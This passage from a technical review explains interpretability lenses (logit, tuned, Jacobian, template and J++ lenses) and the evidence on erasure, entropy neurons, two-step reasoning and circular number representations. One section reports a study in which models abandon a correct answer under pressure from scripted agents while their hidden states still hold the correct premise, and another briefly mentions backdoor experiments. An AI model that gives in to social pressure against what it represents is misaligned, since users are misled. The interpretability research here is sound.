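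The researchers define erasure as a sequence in which one component writes output, others use it, and another removes it. They show the writing and the removal in their experiments, but they don't identify a component that uses the output in between.

### Scores that don't depend on the prompt

Janiak and colleagues next compared attribution scores on 30 texts. At every position, they took the model's two most likely next tokens and computed how much the early head favoured one over the other. They did the same for the part of the six heads' output that came from reading the early head. The two scores had a correlation of −0.702. On average, the six heads cancelled 61% of what the early head appeared to contribute. Looking only at the early head's score would overstate its net effect by a factor of about 2.5, even before counting any erasure in layer 3.

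They then looked for tokens whose unembedding vectors point in the same direction as the early head's output, and chose "bottom", "State", "Church" and the double underscore used in Python. For each token, they wrote a prompt that makes it the natural next token. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than its logit for "top", and the early head has a substantial score in favour of "bottom". This makes it look as if the head detected "top" earlier in the sentence and promoted its opposite.

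But when the researchers replaced the head's input with input from 300 unrelated texts, its score stayed about the same, so the head favours "bottom" regardless of the text. For comparison, they repeated the test on the head with the highest score for each prompt, and those scores changed drastically.

This doesn't prove on its own that the early head has no effect on the prediction. A constant push towards "bottom" would still raise its logit if nothing removed it, so the conclusion also relies on the erasure measurements. The test also tracked the attribution score, not the model's output. Because the researchers searched for tokens that would produce the error, the four prompts show that it can happen but not how often.

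They advise averaging scores over many prompts with different correct answers, and combining attribution with activation patching. Activation patching replaces a component's output in one run with its output from another run, then measures how the model's prediction changes. Unlike a direct score, this measurement includes whatever later layers do with the output.

### Erasure and cancellation in larger models

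The GELU-4L results concern one head in one small model. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) compared what each layer of Llama 3.1 70B adds with the hidden state it adds to. A negative cosine similarity between the two suggests that the layer removes existing content, and a positive one suggests that the layer strengthens it. On ten grade-school maths problems, the similarity was largely negative for most of the first half of the network and turned positive abruptly near the middle. At about the same depth, the logit lens's predictions began to approach the model's final output.

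Hu, Zhou and Zhang's *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found the same pattern in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to reason at length. In their results, the lens readout also became useful late, with the overlap between its top five tokens and the model's final top five first exceeding 0.3 at 86 to 97% of the depth.

This evidence for erasure is weaker than the evidence from GELU-4L. The cosine compares a layer's output with the whole hidden state, so it can't show what the layer removes or whether the layer is responding to that content. Csordás and colleagues also note that when a layer erases and writes at the same time, the measure misses the new content.

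Contributions to the final logit also cancel on a large scale. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) added up the contributions for and against the predicted token in eighteen models of up to 7 billion parameters. In the median model, the contributions against the token were seven times as large as the net result. A net logit of 10, for example, would be the sum of +80 and −70. A component with a score of 5 seems to account for half of that logit, but other components may cancel its contribution.

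Oskin attributes most of the cancelling to moving and organising content in the residual stream, which is broader than erasure. An intervention on a 12-layer model supports the view that most of the scores don't matter to the prediction. Eight components were enough to produce the predicted token when all others at that position were set to zero, but eight random components never produced it in 115 predictions.

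A trained lens could correct some of these errors. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that later attention heads can amplify, cancel or reverse the sign of a head's contribution, and argues that a learned linear map could in principle account for this. Such a map could only approximate these effects, because attention weights depend on the hidden states. But if later heads nearly always erase a certain direction, a tuned lens can learn to ignore it. The lens can't account for an MLP that converts a head's output into the answer nonlinearly.

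### Signals that the unembedding matrix ignores

Lincroft and colleagues also warn of the opposite error, in which the model uses information that never ranks near the top of the readout. The clearest examples come from directions that the unembedding matrix barely responds to.

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last MLP. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by a number that depends on the input. A few neurons in GPT-2 Small have unusually large vectors but almost no direct effect on which tokens score highest. Weight decay makes it unlikely that training would keep these neurons if they did nothing.

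The researchers used a singular value decomposition of $W_U$ to see where the neurons write. The decomposition sorts the directions of the hidden state by how strongly the matrix responds to them. The matrix barely responds to roughly the last dozen of GPT-2 Small's 768 directions, and the neurons write almost entirely into these. Their output makes the hidden state longer, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink. This spreads the probabilities more evenly, which raises their entropy, so researchers call these neurons entropy neurons.

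For example, suppose the two-word model has a third dimension that $W_U$ ignores, and that it normalises with RMSNorm. The final state (0, 2, 0) gives "Mars" a probability of 85%. If a neuron adds 4 in the third dimension, the state becomes (0, 2, 4) and the probability falls to 68%, though "Mars" is still the more likely word. Direct logit attribution gives the neuron a score of zero for both words.

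Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by ablating neurons and measuring the change in the model's loss, then repeating the ablation with LayerNorm's divisor held fixed. Fixing the divisor removed a substantial part of the effect for six entropy neurons, and in some cases most of it, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. They found entropy neurons in five model families, including Llama 2 7B.

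When a passage of 100 tokens appears twice in a row, GPT-2 Small becomes very confident the second time. Holding one entropy neuron at its first-pass average lowered the output's entropy by as much as 70%. The neuron normally limits the model's confidence, which slightly raises the loss when the prediction is right but prevents a large loss when it is wrong.

The logit lens does better here than direct attribution because it applies the final normalisation to the whole hidden state. Once the neuron has written its output, the lens's probabilities reflect the effect. But the order of the words hardly changes, so someone reading only the ranked list would miss the neuron's effect.

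Later work mostly confirms the mechanism. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared GPT-2 Medium with and without LayerNorm and concluded that entropy neurons act through its scaling. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found nearly the same entropy neurons in models before and after post-training. In *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), ablating these neurons changed whether models relied on the prompt or on what they had learned in training, and did so more often than ablating random neurons. Rescaling alone can't change the top word, so entropy neurons presumably have some other effect too. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found that some features in these directions strongly affect entropy, while others do almost nothing when ablated.

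Another signal in such directions affects which tokens attention heads attend to. A head's attention weights over the available tokens must add up to one, so the head has to attend to something even when no token holds useful information. In that case, heads often attend to the first token, which makes it an "attention sink". *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) studies how this happens in Llama 2 models, focusing on the 5% of directions to which $W_U$ responds least.

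In the 13-billion-parameter model, the layer 3 MLP writes a very large vector at the first token, almost entirely within this 5%. Attention heads use it as their sink for most of the network, and the last few layers then erase it and replace it with the prediction for that position. The logit lens would barely register the vector's direction, although the model needs it. Just after layer 3, Cancedda removed the content that both the embedding and unembedding matrices nearly ignore, and the model produced repetitive nonsense.

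Cancedda had expected these directions to hold information about the wider text, kept where it wouldn't interfere with the next word. To test this, he swapped their content between texts, which leaves the first token unchanged because its hidden state is always the same. The sharp loss penalty tied to the last 5% disappeared, but it returned when he filtered only the first token. Another filter kept the last 5% but removed a quarter of all directions after layer 12, and the loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74. This suggests that the hidden content in these models mainly serves attention, so it is a poor example of a fact or an answer that the lens fails to show.

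### Counting letters

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* studies how models answer character-counting prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is". It tests twelve models, half of them instruction-tuned, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. On 10,000 prompts split evenly between the answers 1, 2 and 3, the base models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", while Llama 3.2 3B spread its answers about evenly. The instruction-tuned models reached only around 40%.

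The hidden states nevertheless contain information about the count. For each letter and layer, the researchers trained a probe, here a linear classifier, to predict the count from the hidden state, and tested it only on words it had not seen in training. At the last token of the word, the probes were more than 80% accurate in most layers, whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. At the last token of the prompt, where the model has to answer, accuracy in Qwen2.5 3B stayed below 80%, so some of the information seems to get lost between the two tokens.

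This finding shows that the information can be present even when the right number has a low rank. The model still may not have worked out the answer, because a probe trained for "p" can pick up spelling information stored with the word "apple" even if the model never uses it to answer the question.

The researchers applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts that the model got wrong. At each layer, they subtracted the probability of the correct count from that of the model's eventual answer and interpreted a widening gap as suppression. In Qwen2.5 3B, the next-to-last MLP widened the gap by about 4 percentage points, the last attention step by 9 and the last MLP by 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, almost all the widening, about 7.5 points, came from the last MLP. The larger and instruction-tuned models showed similar patterns.

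However, this gap can widen without any suppression. Suppose that before the last layer the correct count has a probability of 1% and the wrong one 2%, with the rest on words that aren't numbers. If the last layer raises these to 30% and 60%, the gap grows from 1 point to 30, even though both probabilities grew thirtyfold. The analysis also includes only wrong answers, so the gap has to be positive at the end, and if it starts near zero, it must widen somewhere.

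Activation patching provides some independent support. The researchers ran a prompt such as "The number of a's in apple is" and inserted parts of that computation into a run on an altered prompt, for example with "ada" in place of "apple". They measured how far each part moved the model towards the first prompt's correct answer. No attention head stood out as carrying the count. But one late head in Qwen2.5 3B moved the model away from the correct answer by 10 to 15% of the difference between the two runs, as would be expected if it suppresses that answer.

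The study treats patching as less precise than the lens for finding suppression. The patching experiments also used only prompt pairs in which the model favoured the correct count on the original prompt, whereas the lens analysis used prompts the model answered wrongly. A more direct test would ablate the last MLP on the wrongly answered prompts and check whether the correct count becomes the model's top prediction.

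## Two-step factual questions

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out which animal spins webs and then recall how many legs it has. The answer is "8", and the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. If the model takes both steps, some hidden state should contain the concept of a spider. A good lens should therefore list "spider" at some middle layer, even though the model isn't about to output that word.

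The logit lens assumes that a hidden state's content concerns the next token, which is not true of the intermediate answer in a two-step question. A middle layer may also store that answer in different coordinates than the last layer does.

### Looking for the unwritten word

In 2024, Yang and colleagues studied whether models connect two facts internally, without writing down the intermediate step. Their dataset, TwoHopFact, contains 45,595 statements that require such a connection. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, summarise research of this kind as showing that models often identify the intermediate concept, and that they combine the facts far more often when that concept is a country than when it is a year.

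But models sometimes identify the concept too late to use it, as Biran and colleagues found in "Hopping Too Late" (2024). A model applies each layer only once per token. If the layers that can supply a spider's number of legs come before the layer that identifies "spider", the model can't go back to them.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* notes that Li and colleagues used the logit lens to decode intermediate concepts from middle layers, then changed the model's answer by editing the hidden state along the decoded directions.

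In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied two-step questions in an eight-layer transformer, small enough to examine closely, which they trained from scratch on invented facts. Each fact links one entity to another through a relation, and a two-step question consists of a starting entity and two relations. At the position of the first relation, the logit lens gave the intermediate entity a high probability by layer 5. At the position of the second relation, the probability of the final answer began to rise after layer 5.

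To check that the model uses this hidden state, the researchers replaced it with one that the same entity had produced in a different fact. As training went on, the model answered correctly more often despite the replacement. Adding random noise to the state instead lowered performance.

Even so, a visible intermediate entity didn't guarantee a correct answer. The training data contained every fact on its own, but only some facts also appeared in two-step questions. The model learned to answer new questions whose second fact had already appeared in a two-step question. Otherwise, accuracy stayed near chance, although the model knew both facts.

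Zhang and colleagues explain this by what the upper layers learn. They fitted a matrix that predicts the last hidden state from the one at layer 5. The fit was almost perfect for single facts, so the upper layers mostly convert a finished answer into output coordinates. It was much worse for two-step questions, because those layers still have to combine the entity with the second relation. One shouldn't expect a lens with one matrix per layer to perform that step, but it can show the entity that the step starts from.

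### The Jacobian lens

In larger models, representational drift makes the intermediate concept harder to find. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in July 2026, estimates how a change to the hidden state at one layer would carry through to the last layer. If $\delta$ is a small change to the state at layer $l$ and position $t$, the final state at position $t'$ changes by approximately

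$$\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\,\delta$$

The fraction is the Jacobian, a matrix of slopes. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in number $i$ of the final state per unit of change in number $j$ of the earlier state.

The connection with the logit lens follows from the update rule. If one considers a single position and ignores the others, layer $k$ turns $h$ into $h + F_k(h)$, so its own matrix of slopes is $I + F'_k$. Here $I$ is the identity and $F'_k$ contains the slopes of the update. By the chain rule, the matrices of successive layers multiply:

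$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_l} = (I + F'_{L-1})\cdots(I + F'_{l+1})(I + F'_l)$$

Setting every $F'$ to zero reduces the product to the identity, which gives the logit lens. Near the end of the network, only a few factors remain and their product is usually close to the identity, so the two lenses give similar results there.

The Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt, because the layers are nonlinear. Gurnee and colleagues average it over a thousand texts of 128 tokens each, chosen to resemble the data that models train on:

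$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

The lens then decodes a hidden state as

$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l h_l))$$

The average covers the position of the hidden state and all later positions, so the lens can also pick up content that affects later words. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, the published code sums the effects on later positions instead of averaging them, and leaves out the first 16 tokens of each text.

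Averaging is needed because a single prompt's Jacobian reflects how the model uses a concept in that prompt. In the question about webs, strengthening "spider" in the hidden state should raise the score of "8", so a lens built from this prompt alone might return the answer. In most other texts, strengthening "spider" makes the model more likely to write "spider", either immediately or later in the text, and averaging preserves this general tendency.

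In the two-word model from the background section, the later layers rotate every state by a quarter turn. The Jacobian of a rotation is the rotation itself, so the Jacobian lens correctly decodes (2, 0) as "Mars" and (0, −2) as "red". But if the later layers instead added the constant (−2, 2) to every state, the Jacobian would be the identity, because adding a constant doesn't affect the derivative. The Jacobian lens would then wrongly decode (2, 0) as "red", as the logit lens does. The tuned lens can correct for the constant because it includes an offset, which the Jacobian lens lacks.

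Averaging can also cancel a real effect. In the earlier example, a middle layer stores "Mars" as either (2, 0) or (−2, 0), and later layers take the absolute value. If each form occurs in half of all contexts, the slope is 1 in one half and −1 in the other, so the average is 0 and the connection to "Mars" disappears. This fits a result by Ostrow and colleagues, as reported by Petrowitsch and colleagues, that the lens is more likely to find directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay consistent across contexts.

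Fitting the Jacobian lens takes one backward pass per dimension for every text. For the largest GPT-2, with 1,600 dimensions, a thousand texts would take 1.6 million backward passes, though they can run in batches. Reading a hidden state afterwards takes one extra matrix multiplication. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten texts were enough for the Jacobian lens to beat the logit and tuned lenses.

### Six kinds of prompt

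Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on prompts with known intermediate concepts. The prompts covered two-step questions, associations, multilingual text, the order of operations in arithmetic, rhyming poetry and typos. Each concept was a single-token word that was neither in the prompt nor the model's next token. For each prompt, they chose one position in advance and checked whether the concept appeared among the top $k$ tokens at any layer.

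Pass@k is the share of concepts that rank in the top $k$ at their best layer. If "spider" ranks 40th at its best layer, it counts as found for $k = 50$ but not for $k = 10$. To avoid relying on one cutoff, the researchers plotted pass@k against the logarithm of $k$ and measured the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranked the concept first would score 1. Because the axis is logarithmic, moving a concept from rank 20 to rank 10 counts as much as moving it from rank 2 to rank 1.

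The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six kinds of prompt. The logit lens was modestly behind on two-step questions and associations, and substantially behind on the other four. The tuned lens scored lowest on all six and found almost nothing on the association and poetry prompts. It tends to return the next token, which at the chosen position in those prompts was a full stop or a line break.

The lenses rank differently on the usual measure of quality, which is how well they predict the model's output. The tuned lens does best. The Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network, so a lens that finds intermediate concepts well can look like the worst of the three on this measure.

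The comparison has weaknesses. The developers of the Jacobian lens designed and ran it, although they have published the prompts so that others can repeat it. A concept counts as found if it appears at any layer, so a lens whose top words change from layer to layer gets more chances than one that repeats the same words. Pass@k also doesn't measure how many unrelated words surround the right one, and someone who doesn't already know that the concept is "spider" has to pick it out from among them.

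### Mars and red

One of the two-step prompts has "Mars" as its intermediate concept and "red" as its answer. Gurnee and colleagues give layers as percentages of the network's depth, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through. Soon after layer 38, the top word of the Jacobian lens was "color". In later layers it became "Mars" and then "red", as one would expect if the model establishes what the question asks for, identifies the planet and then recalls its colour.

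The logit lens also returned "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea", or unrelated words such as "general". Although the failure was obvious here, it hid the early part of the computation.

The direction each lens assigns to a word helps explain the difference. Around layer 38, the two lenses' directions for the same word are almost perpendicular. Over the next 20 layers or so, their average cosine similarity climbs to about 0.7, an angle of roughly 45 degrees. The lenses' top words rarely match in this range. The readouts converge from about layer 62.

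The tuned lens returned "red" from layer 38 onward because it is trained to match the final output. If that output gives "red" 90% and "Mars" almost nothing, any probability the lens assigns to "Mars" raises its loss. Even if the state at layer 38 contains only hints that the answer is a colour, predicting a likely colour lowers the loss. Gurnee and colleagues describe the tuned lens as inferring what type of token is coming and returning the most likely token of that type.

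The intermediate concept, "Mars", still appeared in some layers of the tuned lens, but it ranked below predictions of the output. A reader who saw "red" at layer 38 would probably conclude that the model already had the answer there, when it may not yet have identified the planet.

On another prompt, which asks in Chinese for the opposite of "small", both the logit and the Jacobian lens returned "opposite" and then "big" or "large". The Jacobian lens also showed "Chinese" one layer earlier. The logit lens did much worse on a protein sequence and on a face drawn with text characters, returning mostly noise throughout. The researchers picked these side-by-side examples to illustrate how the lenses fail, so the examples don't show how often each failure occurs.

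### Swapping the spider for an ant

A readout of "spider" doesn't show that the model uses the concept to count legs. Gurnee and colleagues used ablations and swaps to test whether it does. Both interventions use the direction that a lens assigns to a token, which for the Jacobian lens is the token's row of $W_U J_l$.

On two-step questions, ablating the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as ablating the direction from either of the other lenses. The Jacobian lens's direction is therefore closer to the one the model uses.

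A swap exchanges two concepts and leaves the rest of the hidden state alone. Let the columns of $V$ be the directions of "spider" and "ant". The procedure computes how much of each the state contains, as $c = V^{+}h$, exchanges the two numbers to get $c'$, and writes them back:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V(c' - c)$$

The pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ separates the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in a state even if their directions overlap. The researchers then swapped the two amounts, so a state with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would end up with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". When they did this at every position of the question about webs, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

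They repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, each time replacing the intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. The answer changed to match the new concept in 54% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The gap between Haiku and the other models is eight questions and could be partly due to chance. Swaps along the logit and tuned lenses' directions changed the answer substantially less often on all three models.

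A swap might succeed even if the model doesn't use the concept. If the direction for "spider" happened to overlap with the direction for "8", and "ant" with "6", the swap would simply insert the answer. In that case, it should work at the same layers as a direct swap of "8" for "6". But swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model still had to look up the number of legs.

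The researchers also obtained a direction for each concept without using a lens. For China, for example, they averaged the hidden states from prompts that imply China in different ways, and subtracted the average for all concepts. They split the result into a part that a combination of up to 25 Jacobian-lens directions can reproduce and a remainder. The reproducible part typically accounted for 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers held the reproducible part fixed. The lens therefore misses most of what a hidden state contains about China, but the part it misses contributes little to the answer.

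A broader ablation had a similar result. At each position, the researchers removed the ten strongest Jacobian-lens directions, except those for words the model was about to output. Doing this across a wide range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to almost zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification barely dropped, so the ablation did not simply damage the model's abilities in general.

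A concept in the readout may play no part in the current task. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the hidden states. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the readout about equally often for both tasks, but the swap affected only the answers about authors.

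### Early layers and long words

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the Jacobian lens returns noise, just as the logit lens does. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this may be because these layers don't contain concepts that the model could put into words, or because they contain them in a form that an average over so many later layers doesn't capture.

They also tested this boundary without a lens. They followed text such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. As the proportions changed, the hidden state in the early layers moved gradually from one country to the other. From about layer 38 onward, it stayed close to one country and then jumped to the other. Something in the model changes at this depth, but the early layers could still hold concepts that a better lens would decode.

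There are signs that early layers already hold meaningful concepts. In the vision-adapter experiment, the Jacobian lens distinguished dogs from cats from the first layer on. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* introduces a variant that returns far fewer incoherent words in early layers, at least in the paper's own tests. The variant also sometimes shows concepts that the Jacobian lens never does, especially ones that occur only in those layers. If so, at least some of the early noise comes from the lens.

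Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens is restricted to single tokens. On a question whose intermediate concept was photosynthesis, it could get no closer than "phot". As intermediate concepts grew from one token to four, the lens became much less successful at showing the concept and at changing the answer through a swap. Averaging its scores over the tokens of a word didn't help.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a template lens, which has one direction for each of about 12,700 common words, whatever their number of tokens. For a word $w$, they had Claude write short passages that lead up to $w$ and stop just before it. They averaged the hidden states at the ends of these passages to get $\mu_w$, and computed the direction as

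$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average for all words and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the states. Multiplying by the inverse reduces the weight of dimensions that vary a lot regardless of the word, such as the rogue dimensions that disturb the logit lens. The small term $\lambda I$ keeps the inverse stable.

The template lens ranked "photosynthesis" near the top as a whole word. On 126 two-step questions, it worked about equally well for concepts of every length, and about as well as the Jacobian lens for single-token concepts. It also made new swaps possible. The model was asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, and it changed its answer from "Russian" to "German" when the researchers swapped Tchaikovsky for Beethoven. Swapping only the first tokens of the two names did not produce this change.

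However, the template lens learns from states in which the model is about to write a given word, so, like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips to the answer in early layers. A few words ranked near the top for many unrelated texts, and the researchers had to filter them out. The lens also needs a vocabulary chosen in advance, and each word takes a few hundred runs of the model.

The logit lens needs no fitting, and in the layers where it works, it shows much of the same content as the Jacobian lens.

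### A test on open models

Ni and Zou compared the Jacobian and logit lenses on four open models. They fixed the layers and hypotheses for each model before collecting its test data. In their experiment, the model plays an agent in a discussion and completes a statement about, for example, the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. After it answers "Madrid", three scripted agents claim the answer is Rome, and the model answers again. Nobody in the discussion mentions Spain.

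The researchers read the hidden state where the second answer begins and checked for the original country among the top 100 tokens. To correct for words that rank high regardless of the question, they subtracted the rate at which an unrelated control concept appeared there. The scores below cover only cases where the model gave in and repeated the wrong answer. For the last column, they hid the model's first answer from it.

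| Model | Gave in | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Jacobian lens, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | below 0.03 | 0.25 |

The hidden state can thus contain Spain while the model answers "Rome", and the logit lens would usually miss it. The last column shows that the model can work out the country from the question, so it doesn't just recover Spain from its earlier "Madrid". This doesn't mean the model privately believes the answer is Madrid, and Ni and Zou describe the finding as a represented premise, not a belief.

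The choice of layers favours the Jacobian lens in Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, because the researchers chose layers where it had beaten the logit lens by at least 0.25 on separate development questions. The test on those models therefore shows only whether an existing advantage persists when the model gives in. For Gemma, the rule for choosing layers did not depend on the logit lens. The two lenses scored almost the same (0.61 and 0.54) when Gemma kept its original answer, and differed clearly only when it gave in.

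The cutoff at 100 tokens also affects the comparison. When Ni and Zou compared ranks without it, the logit lens also placed the original concept above the control, about as much as the Jacobian lens did in Qwen3.6-27B and slightly more in Gemma. The logit lens may therefore work just as well for checking whether Spain ranks above Italy. The Jacobian lens has its advantage when a reader has no particular word in mind and looks only at the top of the list.

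Again, being able to read a concept didn't prove that it influenced the answer. Strengthening the original concept along its Jacobian-lens direction returned the two Qwen models to their first answer, but it didn't do this in Gemma, even though the concept was about as easy to read there as in the larger Qwen model. Ni and Zou hadn't preregistered this analysis.

Other attempts to use the lens on open models have had mixed results. *JLence* rebuilt the method for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models and compared its Jacobians with the measured effects of small changes to the hidden state. The two matched to within about 1 to 2%, which confirms the calculation but not the meaning of the words the lens returns. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the method did not replicate on that model. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large production models and left open whether smaller ones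 organise their intermediate concepts in the same way.

### The J++-lens

The Jacobian lens averages over positions where a model does very different things, and some of the Jacobians are noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens, as Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, tries to filter them. It sorts the hidden states of each layer into eight clusters of similar states and averages the Jacobian within each cluster, which gives eight matrices. It then adds these up with weights:

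$$J^{++}_l = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{l,i}\,J_{l,i}$$

A cluster's weight can be small or negative, so a cluster that produces incoherent words can have little effect or even count against those words. The J++-lens also changes the backward pass that computes the Jacobians, using layer-wise relevance propagation to stop noise from building up across layers. Once the weights are fixed, the clusters are no longer needed, and reading a state takes one matrix per layer, as before.

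Clustering could help only partly with the kind of cancellation described above. If the contexts that store "Mars" as (2, 0) and those that store it as (−2, 0) fall into different clusters, each cluster keeps its own slope. But the final lens adds the clusters into a single matrix, and no single matrix can decode both forms as "Mars". Changing the weights to decode one form better makes the lens decode the other worse.

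The weights are fitted on questions with labelled intermediate concepts. For example, a prompt might ask how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, and the fitting procedure rewards weights that make the lens return "heart". The ordinary Jacobian lens, by contrast, needs only generic text. A high score on similar two-step questions would partly reflect how the weights were fitted, so a fair comparison needs concepts, and preferably types of question, that the fitting didn't include.

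The risk of overfitting is smaller than for the tuned lens, because the procedure chooses only eight weights per layer rather than a whole matrix. Those weights could still favour whatever the labelled questions have in common, such as intermediate concepts that are concrete nouns. In one check on unrelated material, the backdoor experiments of Petrowitsch and colleagues, the J++-lens improved the readout of weight differences in all twelve settings. These experiments don't test whether the lens finds the unwritten steps of new questions.

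## Arithmetic and counting

In the spider question, the Jacobian lens has one direction for "spider" and another for "ant", and swapping them changes the answer. Numbers and days of the week, however, come in an order, and language models often store such values as points along a curve. A lens can read a curve if its directions fit the curve's shape, but the logit lens takes its directions from the unembedding matrix, and these may not fit.

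### Days of the week on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for such curves with sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They grouped similar directions and looked at the part of the hidden states that each group accounts for. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle, in calendar order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months.

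As an example, number the days from Monday ($k = 0$) to Sunday ($k = 6$) and place day $k$ at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a unit circle, neighbouring days are 51.4 degrees apart. Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Adding days means turning around the circle. "Two days after" is a turn of 102.9 degrees, which takes Saturday from 257.1 degrees to 360 degrees, Monday's position.

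No single direction can identify the day. Along the horizontal axis, for example, Tuesday and Sunday are both at 0.62. Engels and colleagues call a feature like this irreducible, meaning that it doesn't split into two independent features or into two that never occur together. The latitude and longitude of a place, by contrast, could be two independent features.

But a linear map can read the circle, because the circle lies in a plane. If the seven points above are the rows of a matrix and the hidden state is at day $k$, the score for day $j$ is $\cos(2\pi(j-k)/7)$, which is 1 for the correct day and at most 0.62 for any other. Engels and colleagues make the same point about their title. The features are linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and "non-linear" only in that this subspace has more than one dimension.

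The logit lens can fail when the circle does not line up with the rows of $W_U$ for the seven day names. If those rows lie in the same plane but are turned by 102.9 degrees, the row for "Monday" points to where the middle layer stores Wednesday. The lens then reads Wednesday as "Monday" and is two days off for every input, with the same confidence as a correct readout. If the rows are perpendicular to the plane, the circle adds nothing to any day's score, and the rest of the hidden state determines the readout. A lens with the right matrix could correct either problem.

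The evidence that models calculate with these circles is mixed. Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles while Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answered questions that require adding days or months, and concluded that the models use the circles. But *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht and colleagues, 2026) argues that Llama answers such questions with ordinary base-10 addition. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites that work as showing that a model can store a cyclic concept on a circle without using the circle to calculate.

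Gupta and colleagues also tested whether positions between the days on the circle carry meaning. Engels and colleagues had found that an early time of day shifts the hidden state towards the previous day and a late one shifts it towards the next, as if positions between days represented times of day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but explicit clock times moved the hidden state by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Pushing the hidden state halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push along a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

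They also found that moving the hidden state around the circle at layer 2 changed the output little near each day and quickly between days. The circle therefore behaved more like seven separate states than a continuous scale. This should make the days easier for a lens to read, because it needs only seven well-placed directions.

In ordinary text, the preceding words shift the hidden states for all seven days together. In 16-token excerpts from web pages, the hidden states for a given day were scattered around their average by 0.65 radii of the circle. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the day in each excerpt with the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii. In the example above, a sideways shift of 0.48 radii would move a state past the midpoint between two days. Even a lens whose directions fit the circle perfectly could therefore produce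 the wrong day, unless other dimensions of the hidden state correct the error.

### Numbers on a helix

A circle suits quantities that repeat. Ordinary numbers keep growing, but their last digit repeats every ten steps. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found both patterns in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They describe the hidden state for a number $a$ as a matrix $C$ applied to nine functions of $a$:

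$$\left[\,a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\,\right] \quad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

With a single period $T$, this is a helix, a curve that circles while moving steadily in one direction. With four periods, the number has a position on a line and on four circles. The circle with period 2 separates odd from even numbers, the one with period 10 gives the last digit, and the one with period 100 gives a rough position within the hundred.

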